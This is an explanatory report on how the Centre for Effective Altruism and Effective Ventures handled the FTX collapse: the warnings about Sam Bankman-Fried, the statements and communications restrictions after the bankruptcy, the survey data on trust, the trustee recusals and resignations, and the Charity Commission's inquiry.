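# How the Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures Responded to the Collapse of FTX

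## The charities involved and their ties to Sam Bankman-Fried

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences and its main public discussion site, the EA Forum, and supports its local groups. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, CEA was a project inside Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and a former member of EV's American board. Two of EV's trustees held posts in his philanthropy.

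### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate from its own money, but he moved billions of dollars of those deposits to Alameda, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, 2024). He had colleagues alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. The money went to investments, real estate, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. Lenders and investors received false financial statements.

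FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Kaplan found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026) and has since asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, 2026).

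### Effective Ventures and its names

EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The umbrella was then called the Centre for Effective Altruism. A project inside it later took that name, and the umbrella became Effective Ventures. Press reports about "CEA's board" in 2018 therefore refer to the board of the umbrella charity, which was responsible for every project under it. "CEA US" in those reports is the charity now called EV US.

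By 2022 EV was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status, bank accounts and administration to projects that are not charities themselves. It housed about a dozen projects, including CEA, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the grant-maker EA Funds, the donor advisory group Longview Philanthropy, the magazine *Asterisk* and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Legally, a grant to any of these projects was a grant to EV, so problems with one project's donor could affect all the others.

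EV UK and EV US were separate legal entities, each with its own board of volunteers. Neither had a chief executive, so the boards made decisions that an executive would normally make. EV's only in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered all the projects operating in the UK; EV US had no full-time lawyer. Trustees gave EV more hours than most charities ask of their boards, but they spread those hours over a dozen projects. EV also had no policy for what would happen if one project ran out of money or brought bad publicity on the rest.

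### Bankman-Fried as donor, employee and board member

Bankman-Fried's ties to the charities predated FTX. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of CEA, met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, a strategy effective altruists call "earning to give". Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street. Before 2017 he gave 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000, when the project had raised only about £1 million in total. Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* describes him as one of CEA's largest donors in the same years.

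He then worked for CEA for about two months as director of development, immediately before founding Alameda. His co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been CEA's chief executive. Most of the early staff came from the movement, and so did the capital. TIME reports that the donor Luke Ding invested $6 million and the donor Jaan Tallinn lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. The founders planned to give half the profits to EA causes.

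Bankman-Fried also sat on the board of CEA US. According to Kerry Vaughan, he served from 2016 to 2019. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, a set of comments on the EA Forum, MacAskill (2024) confirms that Bankman-Fried was a member in early 2018. He says Bankman-Fried agreed to step down in mid-2019, when CEA began to reform the board.

Much larger sums came in 2022, when FTX set up the FTX Foundation, with a grant-making arm called the Future Fund. In under nine months the fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes. TIME counted $13.9 million for CEA and $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), from the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, gives a smaller figure because it covers only what EV UK still held when FTX failed: £3.3 million and a further $300,000, which EV later repaid.

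Two EV trustees helped give this money away. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, was a founding trustee of EV UK and a member of both boards, according to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023). MacAskill, a trustee of EV UK, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The regulator later criticised the two men's overlapping roles at the charity that received FTX money and the philanthropy that gave it, but found no evidence that either had acted against the charity's interests.

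MacAskill also endorsed Bankman-Fried. In a 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill texted him an offer to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!" MacAskill has since said that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment and that he only wanted to put the two in touch. He says he was in contact with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his very large fortune.

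### The 2018 dispute at Alameda

By the time of these endorsements, some people in the movement had known for four years of serious complaints about Bankman-Fried. The complaints dated from Alameda's first months, when the firm had started to lose money and some of its staff could not say how much it had left. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that Alameda lacked a clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades.

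In early April 2018, Mac Aulay and three other executives confronted Bankman-Fried at the firm's office in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he refused. In a planning document for the meeting, which TIME reviewed, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He turned them down the next day. All four left, along with about half of the 30 employees. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) quotes Mac Aulay's later public statement that she had resigned partly over "risk management and business ethics". Bankman-Fried declined, through a lawyer, to answer TIME's questions.

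### What reached CEA's leaders, and MacAskill's account

Accounts differ on how much of this reached the people running the movement. TIME reported that at least three people cautioned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky were also warned. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the EA funder Open Philanthropy when the article appeared. TIME relied on emails and interviews with four people familiar with the conversations. They said Mac Aulay had warned that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, that he had manoeuvred to own all of Alameda after promising otherwise, and that he showed a pattern of unethical behaviour. In one email among senior figures, a person wrote that they had asked MacAskill about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness and that he had dismissed the concern as "rumor".

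Bouscal, a friend of Mac Aulay's, was with her in an airport in late 2018 around the time Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill by phone. Bouscal's impression was that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in 2024 that he had spoken to the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate them. When TIME first asked, MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing the investigation EV had commissioned. Karnofsky did not respond.

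Two news outlets also reported steps more formal than conversation. Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried was an investor, reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action. TIME reported that CEA conducted an internal investigation in 2019, partly led by MacAskill, into matters relating to CEA and Alameda. Each report relies on one unnamed source, and the two may well describe the same episode, with one of the dates wrong. CEA declined to comment to Semafor and did not explain to TIME why Bankman-Fried had left its board.

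MacAskill, who does not mention a review, writes that after the dispute he asked an investor who had been closely involved whether Bankman-Fried should be removed from the board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee separately suggested that Bankman-Fried should leave because he brought no particular skills to the board and did nothing for its diversity, and because CEA now employed people from Alameda who were unhappy with him.

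MacAskill says he took no part in the dispute and heard about it only afterwards. People who had left described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down when he should have accepted a lower return. "In hindsight, this was absolutely a foreshadowing," he writes. At the time, he took it to mean that Alameda would probably fail. When Alameda and FTX prospered instead, and well-known investors put money in, he concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

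He adds that the critics seemed to agree. The investor had kept money in Alameda, though less of it. During 2022, former Alameda people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, took its grants and traded on FTX, and some kept a large share of their savings on the exchange. Several of those who had left or cut their investment checked his summary and told him it was accurate. One former employee wrote in 2023 of having "conceded epistemic defeat" after the company that was supposed to fail had made billions.

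This is decent evidence of what insiders believed in 2022, though weaker than it looks. In a comment on MacAskill's Forum post, huw objected that staying friendly with FTX meant staying close to its money, so the critics' return is weak evidence that their fears had gone. The same objection applies to the leaders, whose organisations were receiving the grants.

MacAskill's account and TIME's differ on when he was warned about Bankman-Fried and what he was told. TIME places the warnings both in the weeks before the April confrontation and in the months after it, but it groups the three recipients together, and the only conversation with MacAskill that it dates precisely was in late 2018. The accounts may therefore differ less on timing than they appear to, since he could have been warned only after the confrontation and others before it. Their descriptions of the warnings are harder to reconcile.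 TIME's sources say they complained to him of dishonesty, while his own list of what he heard includes only faults of management and temperament. He does not say in that list whether anyone also questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty, and another commenter asked him about this. The gap became one of the main reasons people demanded a public account of the warnings.

### The Slack message of July 2022

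Another warning came in July 2022, four months before the collapse, in a private Slack group where senior figures in the movement discussed risks to its public image. A member passed on a remark from someone in government who had been investigating a person for a crime and then realised that this person was "on the board of CEA" or ran EA "or something". Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported the message in the New Yorker article *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* (2022), and the quotations here come from the passage reproduced in the Forum post *Insider EA content in Gideon Lewis-Kraus's recent New Yorker*.

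The member added that Bankman-Fried already had a very bad reputation in some circles and that people tied it closely to EA. The member also said it might get much worse, but admitted having no data on this. A participant told Lewis-Kraus that the message drew little reaction beyond thanks for raising the issue. MacAskill told the New Yorker that he did not recall seeing the warnings it described.

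The message is hard to weigh as evidence. It was second-hand, the article left out the type of crime, and the official's information was out of date, since Bankman-Fried had left the board three years earlier. It was still the only reported warning that mentioned a criminal investigation, and it went to a group whose work included this kind of risk. Nobody has publicly established who read it or whether anyone followed it up.

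### Warnings about character and evidence of fraud

Nobody who warned the leaders in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen a fraud of this size. Prosecutors date the scheme from 2019, after the four executives had resigned. An early Alameda employee notes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda. In the employee's view, TIME's case must be that leaders who knew Bankman-Fried's character could have predicted that something bad would happen, and that they did too little with that knowledge.

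The two kinds of warning overlap somewhat. Bouscal told TIME that Bankman-Fried treated all of Alameda's money as "one pool". In the discussion under MacAskill's post, Jason, a frequent Forum commenter, took this as a sign of fraud. David Manheim replied that a firm trading its own capital has no reason to separate it, and that the problem arose with FTX customers' deposits. Manheim seems right about the pool, since those deposits did not exist in 2018. Jason's other example is stronger. In their document, the executives also accused Bankman-Fried of misreporting numbers and keeping bad results from investors, and lying to investors is close to a definition of fraud. But TIME does not report that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky saw the document.

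Forecasts made before the collapse give some idea of how much risk well-informed people saw in FTX. Jonas V, another commenter under MacAskill's post, wrote that his old prediction logs put the risk of FTX losing customers' funds at 10% a year in November 2021 and 5% in March 2022. He said several others had made estimates of 10 to 15% up to late 2021, but he knew of nobody who still thought the risk was that high in late 2022, when the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 1.3%. By then FTX had survived a crash in cryptocurrency prices, raised money from the venture capital firm Sequoia and passed an audit.

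A one-in-ten yearly chance that an exchange loses its customers' money is alarming, and it might have justified keeping some distance from FTX. According to Jonas V., some people with reservations about Bankman-Fried recommended leaving FTX's name off the Future Fund. He told one person about the concerns he knew of, including that FTX was recklessly spending its dollars to prop up the price of its own token, but when he checked later, that person had forgotten most of what he said. The losses he had in mind, though, were from hackers and bad investments. He wrote that he was not familiar with financial regulation and did not think he had ever considered that FTX might be failing to keep customers' money separate. He lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

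## The statements of November 2022 and the limits then placed on speaking

### Statements from 10 to 23 November

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The journalist Teddy Schleifer posted their open letter on Twitter, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and it also appeared on the EA Forum. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind their funding. They condemned FTX's leaders "to the extent that" those leaders had been deceptive or dishonest. They also warned grantees that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its committed grants. The letter did not mention that two of its five signatories, Beckstead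 and MacAskill, were trustees of EV UK.

MacAskill wrote more on Twitter on 11 November, in a thread he reposted on the Forum the next day. Based on press reports, he thought it more likely than not that FTX's senior leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. He said he was outraged if they had deceived people and misused the money, but would apologise if new information cleared FTX. He linked to passages in which he and others in the movement had argued against "ends justify the means" reasoning. He also accepted that some of the goodwill FTX enjoyed came from ideas he had spent his career promoting, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

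He mentioned his unpaid post at the Future Fund, but not his seat on EV UK's board, his part in Bankman-Fried's choice of career, or the complaints he had heard after the 2018 dispute.

On 12 November, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published *Statement on recent events* (2022), which was about a hundred words long and signed "Max", for its executive director, Max Dalton. CEA said that if Bankman-Fried and other executives had lied to or defrauded customers, they had not acted on the principles of effective altruism. It added that effective altruism "is not about a single individual" and expressed sympathy for FTX's customers. It did not mention that Bankman-Fried had been a CEA employee, board member and donor. The conditional wording is easy to defend, since prosecutors did not charge him until December. CEA knew its own history, so uncertainty about FTX does not explain the omissions,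 but legal caution might.

80,000 Hours, another EV project, was more candid. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), it admitted that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's success, held him up as a positive example and written about encouraging him to earn to give. It began removing those endorsements from its site but, for transparency, left up some pages that mentioned him. The statement did not mention the money he had given the organisation.

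Karnofsky first wrote that he had no special insight into FTX and that not all the facts seemed to be in. On 13 November he added that he now thought it "very likely that FTX engaged in outrageous, unacceptable fraud". He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but was pausing most new commitments in the areas FTX had funded while it worked out how much to raise its funding bar. He answered "No" to the question of whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge sums for good causes.

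The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which had received FTX-related donations, did not publish a statement until 23 November, but gave more detail about itself than CEA had. In *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation*, Rowe, Wildeford and Davis (2022) reported that the organisation's finances were stable, that it planned no layoffs and that lawyers were looking into whether it might have to return donations. They also disclosed that staff had rehearsed the loss of FTX's funding in August, because of the size of the grants and the failure rate of cryptocurrency projects. They regretted not having shared these risk assessments more widely.

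Their statement unequivocally condemned "any potential fraud" at FTX. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, objected. He had heard people in the movement discuss hard cases about lying for years, and he did not believe they had come to oppose every kind of fraud in a month. Jason, the Forum commenter, replied that a journalist may quote any single sentence of a public statement, so each has to stand on its own, which leaves little room for nuance. That explains the wording reasonably well, but Habryka also complained that people needed observations and hypotheses about what had gone wrong, and most of the November statements offered few.

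### The first replies on the Forum

Under the resignation letter, a reader asked about Kerry Vaughan's claim that Bankman-Fried had behaved unethically years earlier and that leaders had known. Vaughan replied that he was not accusing anyone at the Future Fund of knowing about a fraud. He also wrote that most of the people who left Alameda in 2018 had signed non-disclosure agreements in exchange for severance pay. Former employees answered that their agreements did not bar them from criticising the firm, and Vaughan's source conceded having probably misremembered. One former employee assumed that ex-colleagues were keeping quiet because they feared the coming trouble over FTX.

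Commenters on MacAskill's thread asked more personal questions. One thought it fair for him to feel betrayed but "much more important" that he explain his own part in the story. Another asked why he had helped connect Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk about a possible investment of up to $15 billion in Twitter, how many people he had consulted, and whether he had regarded Bankman-Fried's fortune as a resource for the movement. Months later, the second commenter still thought the questions were valid but regretted having been "too hostile, overconfident, and not genuinely curious enough".

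Others defended MacAskill by noting that traders and investors who could have made or saved billions by spotting the fraud had missed it, so it seemed unfair to expect an adviser to a charitable fund to catch it. They added that FTX looked like an ordinary exchange that made its money from fees, and that its executives had every reason to hide what else it was doing. Critics replied that venture capitalists did not know Bankman-Fried as MacAskill did, and had not heard from the people who left Alameda.

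One commenter quoted a friend, a small-time cryptocurrency trader, who had written in August that Bankman-Fried "comes across a bit evil" and that the exchange and the trading firm were barely separate. The friend kept his money on FTX anyway and lost most of his savings.

The comparison with investors is a good answer to the charge that MacAskill should have detected the fraud. It does not address what he had been told in 2018 or why he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Musk, which only he could explain. He drafted replies to the comments at the time but did not post them.

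### EV's communications policy

By then EV had restricted what its staff and trustees could say. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of EV US in January 2023 and later of CEA, published a history of the policy in 2024. He had not been the policy's main designer and had to rely on other people for parts of the history.

In November and December 2022, staff and trustees needed central approval to say anything publicly about FTX. EV loosened the rule a little in late December. In February 2023 it narrowed the restricted subjects to EV's relationship with FTX and EV's legal structure, and supplied some pre-approved wording. People could then discuss FTX in general, but Forum readers had been asking about EV's relationship with FTX, which was still restricted. By October 2024 people needed approval only to discuss the details of EV's settlement with the FTX estate, the legal implications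 for EV or its fellow grantees, and EV's legal structure.

Shakeel Hashim, CEA's head of communications, had warned Forum readers in November to expect much less communication than they would want. He wrote that "this sucks" and cited legal risk, a shortage of reliable information and the workload. He did not tell them that people at EV needed permission to speak. Robinson later thought EV should have explained this policy more clearly in public. Two board members, Becca Kagan and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had intended to explain it but resigned first. Robinson meant to finish their drafts but gave priority to other problems.

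EV mainly feared a lawsuit from FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was trying to recover money for creditors and could pursue charities that had received gifts. The estate's lawyers, Robinson wrote, "are paid to get as much money from you as possible", and they might use any careless statement against EV. EV did not yet know the facts well enough to avoid making one. Even working out how much FTX money it held took time, because EV had to establish which of its two charities held what, whether gifts from Alameda counted, how much its projects had already spent and which promised grants had never arrived.

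Legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, made this harder. A charity can lose that right by disclosing what its lawyers said, so EV was wary of telling staff why they had to keep quiet. It also had to work out what EV UK and EV US could safely tell each other. British law protects less of this material and lawsuits are more common in America, so a careless exchange between the two charities could leave them with the weaker protection and the higher risk of being sued.

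Another reason was EV's umbrella structure. A lawsuit over something CEA said would have cost every project, including those with no interest in FTX, so EV chose a more cautious policy than some projects might have chosen alone.

CEA gave similar advice to people outside EV. In *Media attention on EA (again)*, a member of its staff warned readers that any public comment about FTX "could have legal implications". A lawyer argued in *The relative silence on FTX/SBF* that people should stay quiet for the sake of others as well as themselves, since even a blameless witness with nothing useful to say can spend many hours with an attorney who charges hundreds of dollars an hour. Someone replied that the lawyer had described the downsides of speaking without comparing them to the downsides of silence.

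### The argument over waiting

Habryka attacked the policy in the replies to Hashim, accusing CEA and other organisations of treating their own legal risk as if it were the movement's. He thought that if the movement had played a part in one of the century's biggest frauds, its leaders should accept a few hundred hours of legal proceedings in order to learn from it. He also argued that people whose plans depended on FTX's money needed information quickly, and that early accounts would be less distorted by hindsight. Habryka himself was still keeping confidential some of what he had heard about Bankman-Fried.

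An anonymous commenter answered that nothing was urgent for anyone but grantees, and that the organisations were "damned if they're risk-averse and damned if they're not". Karnofsky also preferred to wait. In *My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold, not hot*, he argued that a public discussion of the warning signs would be more honest and more productive once the situation had settled. He guessed that this would take weeks or months, not years.

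MacAskill writes that he drafted a blog post soon after the collapse. His personal lawyers strongly opposed publishing it, on the general ground that people who talk about ongoing cases often regret it. Advisers told him things would be clearer by January 2023. By March he had a post ready, but the law firm Mintz had begun an investigation for EV and feared that his account would influence other witnesses. As he recalls, the firm indicated that it might come close to resigning if he published. EV generally wanted to follow Mintz's view and could not share the firm's legal advice with him, so he could not judge its reasons. The investigation and the bankruptcy settlement were over by December 2023, and he published his comments in April 2024, about seventeen months after the collapse.

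His account only partly fits the complaint that EV silenced him. His own lawyers were the first to oppose his speaking, and he cannot remember EV's view at that point. By March the main obstacle was an investigation that many of his critics wanted. He says he still feels "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been, and wishes he had assumed from the start that everything would take years.

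Robinson criticises the policy but remains "very unsure" that adopting it was a mistake, because it may have protected people from undeserved lawsuits and the board members lacked the legal experience to overrule their advisers. He writes that EV was fairly confident even at the time that the rules were too conservative. When its leaders pressed outside lawyers for their reasoning, they often found the advice too broad, and some people at EV came to believe that the original advice on privilege was wrong. Changes to the rules confused staff so much that some stayed silent on subjects they were already free to discuss again. Robinson thinks the policy "seriously worsened community sense-making" and contributed to a loss of trust in leaders and institutions.

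It is hard to check whether silence prevented any lawsuits. When Jonas V. asked under MacAskill's post which bad outcomes it had averted, Jason could offer only plausible ones, chiefly a lawsuit that forced EV to hand over embarrassing documents. Jason had little doubt that silence served the individuals most exposed. He was less sure that it served EV, because he thought EV's lawyers would give too little weight to the health of the wider movement. He also noted that disclosure can discourage a lawsuit when the facts are favourable.

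The restrictions of the first weeks seem to me like ordinary prudence, because EV could not yet say how much FTX money it had.

The later months are harder to defend, because by then EV's leaders suspected the rules were too broad but kept putting off narrowing them.

### What surveys found about trust

The best evidence on how the movement itself reacted comes from December 2022, when the strictest rules were in force. Rethink Priorities, working with CEA, added questions about FTX to its annual survey of the community and collected 1,312 responses. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, by David Moss and Willem Sleegers, found that average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than respondents remembered it being before the collapse. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% reported a fall and 4% a rise.

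More respondents had concerns about organisations such as CEA and Open Philanthropy (58%) and the leaders of those organisations (48%) than about the movement's principles (25%). Nearly a third (31%) had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership. Large majorities still tended to trust CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, though CEA was the least trusted of the three. The most engaged respondents trusted CEA less than other respondents did.

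In a Rethink Priorities survey, 47% of respondents agreed that the EA community had responded well so far, and 21% disagreed. This is weak support for EV's policy, because "the EA community" included the people on the Forum demanding answers. The survey also closed before TIME reported the earlier warnings. Rethink Priorities cautions that the sample leans towards highly engaged people, and that anger over FTX could have made people either more likely to respond or more likely to have left the community.

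Rethink Priorities ran another survey between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, with 398 respondents. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 in the survey taken after the collapse. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further. About 46% wanted the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% did not, and 41% agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership". The comparison between the surveys is rough because the later sample was smaller and came mostly from people who had agreed to follow-up surveys.

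Neither survey can isolate the effect of silence. In the year between them, there was also a sexual misconduct case involving an EV trustee, and OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Among people who explained their dissatisfaction in the second survey, 20% named leadership as a very important reason and 13% named FTX. Some comments link the silence to a loss of trust. When CEA staff published a summary of the survey results in mid-2023, one reader wrote that their trust had fallen because leaders "seemed to stop communicating, citing legal reasons".

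That summary concluded that FTX had not affected overall sentiment towards the movement very much. Several readers disagreed. One argued that people who dislike a community tend to leave it, so satisfaction scores rarely fall outside a narrow range near the top, and a drop of half a point or more is large.

### The wider public

The optimistic reading fits the general public better, mainly because few people had heard of effective altruism. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers on American campuses spoke to 233 students who had heard of it, and only 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. About 99% of American adults who knew of the movement did not mention FTX. Those who knew of both had a much lower opinion of effective altruism, although that estimate is very uncertain.

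*Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* checked whether respondents really knew the term and estimated awareness at 3%, or about 1% under a stricter test. It found no dramatic increase between May 2022 and October 2023. Rethink Priorities has continued to track awareness and attitudes, and surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025.

Participation figures are less reassuring than the opinion polls. The movement's newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month before the collapse and lost 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70% in 2023. The loss of FTX's money for outreach probably explains part of this. 80,000 Hours' figures showed no large effect. The Centre for Effective Altruism describes the fall in engagement with its own programmes in 2023 and 2024 as moderate, and reports growth of 20 to 25% in 2025.

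## Recusals, resignations, repayment and the regulator's inquiry

### The boards' first decisions

EV's trustees restricted what staff could say but acted fairly quickly on other matters. On 19 November 2022, eight days after the bankruptcy, EV UK filed a serious incident report with the Charity Commission. Charities in England and Wales file such reports when they face a significant loss of money or harm to their work or reputation. The trustees disclosed that EV UK held FTX money and that two of them, Beckstead and MacAskill, had roles in FTX's philanthropy.

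The Commission asked for more detail. On 2 December the trustees replied that they had excluded the two men from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy, and called them "non-participating" trustees. Both men kept their seats. EV later explained that the recusals also affected many decisions for which the consequences of FTX's collapse were important background. Such decisions made up much of the boards' work in 2023.

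The other trustees kept the FTX money apart from the charity's other funds. According to the Charity Commission, they also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. Dealing with money that you suspect comes from crime can be an offence, and this defence protects people who ask the agency first.

EV UK appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive that November, and EV US appointed Robinson in January 2023. Even with executives in place, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. The two charities also loosened their legal tie in December 2022, when EV UK ceased to be the sole member of EV US, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025).

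EV had a more immediate money problem than the public knew. It had counted on receiving millions more from FTX over the following years. In 2022 some of its projects had spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid, so they were in effect spending general funds that EV had not committed to them. Robinson later called this embarrassing and "a clear mistake". Lempel told Forum readers in early 2023 that EV UK did not depend on FTX money for its future operations.

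### Departures from the boards

Rebecca Kagan resigned from the EV US board in April 2023. EV attributed her decision to disagreements with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months. She explained her reasons publicly in 2024. The board elected Robinson and Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy. They joined Beckstead and Nicole Ross, a CEA employee.

A Forum commenter pointed out that all four worked or had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, and called the arrangement a "conflict of interest nightmare". Another commenter noted that Robinson and Ross, as EV staff, would have to withdraw from some votes, and that Beckstead had to withdraw from anything about FTX. Rose was therefore the only member who was neither recused on FTX questions nor an EV employee.

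Beckstead left both boards on 23 August 2023. He wrote that he had been recused from "a substantial fraction of business on both boards", that this made it hard to contribute, and that it might not change for a while. MacAskill left the EV UK board on 21 September. According to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK*, he had decided several months earlier to leave but had meant to stay until EV found new trustees. The search took longer than expected, and he was still recused from much of the board's work.

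Most of the replies to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* were warm. MacAskill, who was still a trustee, wrote that Beckstead had essentially been a third co-founder of Giving What We Can. Someone who had led CEA said they would have done a much worse job without Beckstead's advice.

In a long comment, one reader wrote that they could not see what had changed between November and August, since Beckstead gave recusals dating from November as his reason for leaving. If EV had lacked replacements, the commenter argued, finding them should have been one of the first problems it solved. The commenter also accused EV's trustees, including MacAskill, of having effectively ignored concerns about Bankman-Fried's business ethics while promoting him. They apologised for possibly changing the mood of a farewell post, but worried that "not enough lessons have been learned from FTX".

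When MacAskill left a month later, readers were quicker to criticise. One called the two resignations "a really good call" because of the conflicts of interest. A second agreed but thought the men should have resigned sooner. A third said their other contributions did not justify dismissing questions about how the boards were run.

The official reason for Beckstead and MacAskill's departures does not explain why they took nine and ten months to leave. A shortage of trustees probably accounts for much of the delay. Two other EV UK trustees, Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel, had also wanted to leave in early 2023 but stayed about a year longer while EV looked for replacements. Ross stayed on the American board for similar reasons. Robinson writes that the posts were stressful and publicly exposed, that British law makes it very hard to pay trustees, and that, before the settlement with FTX's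 estate, candidates could not see the confidential legal advice they would rely on.

This is a fair defence of keeping two experienced people for the boards' ordinary business, but a weaker answer to the objection, because neither man could help with the FTX decisions that took up so much of the other trustees' time.

By the time Robinson described EV's reforms in 2024, everyone who had sat on either board when FTX collapsed had left. His reasons for the turnover include burnout, recusals, disagreements and an allegation of misconduct. EV had earlier looked for board members with a background in fields such as philosophy. It now put more weight on operational experience and made integrity an explicit criterion. Candidates had to list controversies that might surface about them. EV also sought references from people it had chosen itself, and gave the heads of its projects a chance to object.

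### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022. Such an inquiry allows the regulator to demand documents and answers, appoint an interim manager or replace trustees. When the Commission announced the inquiry, it said there was "no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at this time". Lempel wrote that EV was not particularly surprised, given how much money had come from FTX and how many conflicts of interest were possible.

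Some Forum readers expected a worse outcome. One skimmed five published inquiry reports on other charities and found misconduct and regulatory action in all of them. Another looked at ten and found that four of the charities had closed and that the Commission had intervened over the trustees in four more. Others replied that many of those inquiries had begun with obvious wrongdoing, and that the Commission might be quicker to open an inquiry into a large charity.

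The Commission examined whether the charity's assets were at risk and whether the trustees were protecting them as the law requires. It also examined how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest. On 12 February 2023 the trustees reported a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee that happened before that person joined the board. The trustees investigated and found no wider pattern. The Commission thought their revised safeguarding policies could still be stronger and advised them on this.

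The regulator published its report on 22 May 2024, after a seventeen-month inquiry. On the charity's finances, it found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse, protected the charity's funds and complied with their legal duties.

The regulator was more critical of how EV was run before the collapse. It was sometimes unclear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. EV's governing document had rules on managing conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise or report them. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. EV also did not follow or regularly review its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

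The Commission nevertheless found no evidence of "any unmanaged conflicts of interest" over FTX Foundation money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. A charity can lack a system for catching conflicts and still come to no harm from one, so these findings are consistent. But a charity that does not ask its trustees to declare conflicts will also have fewer records of them, which makes the absence of records slightly weaker evidence that there were none. The Commission did, however, use its legal powers several times to get information from the trustees and third parties, so it did not have to rely on what EV volunteered.

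The Charity Commission imposed no penalty. Apart from its demands for information, the only regulatory action it listed was formal advice to the trustees in January 2024. Its head of investigations, Amy Spiller, said in a press release that EV was "on a surer footing for the future" (Charity Commission, 2024).

EV's response was selective. In a statement the same day, Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Commission's conclusion that EV had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". EV left out the part of the sentence that identified "these things" as weaknesses in the charity and its governance. It also described its stronger policies without mentioning that it had not followed the old ones. Its headline claim, that the inquiry found no wrongdoing, is close to the wording of the Commission's press release.

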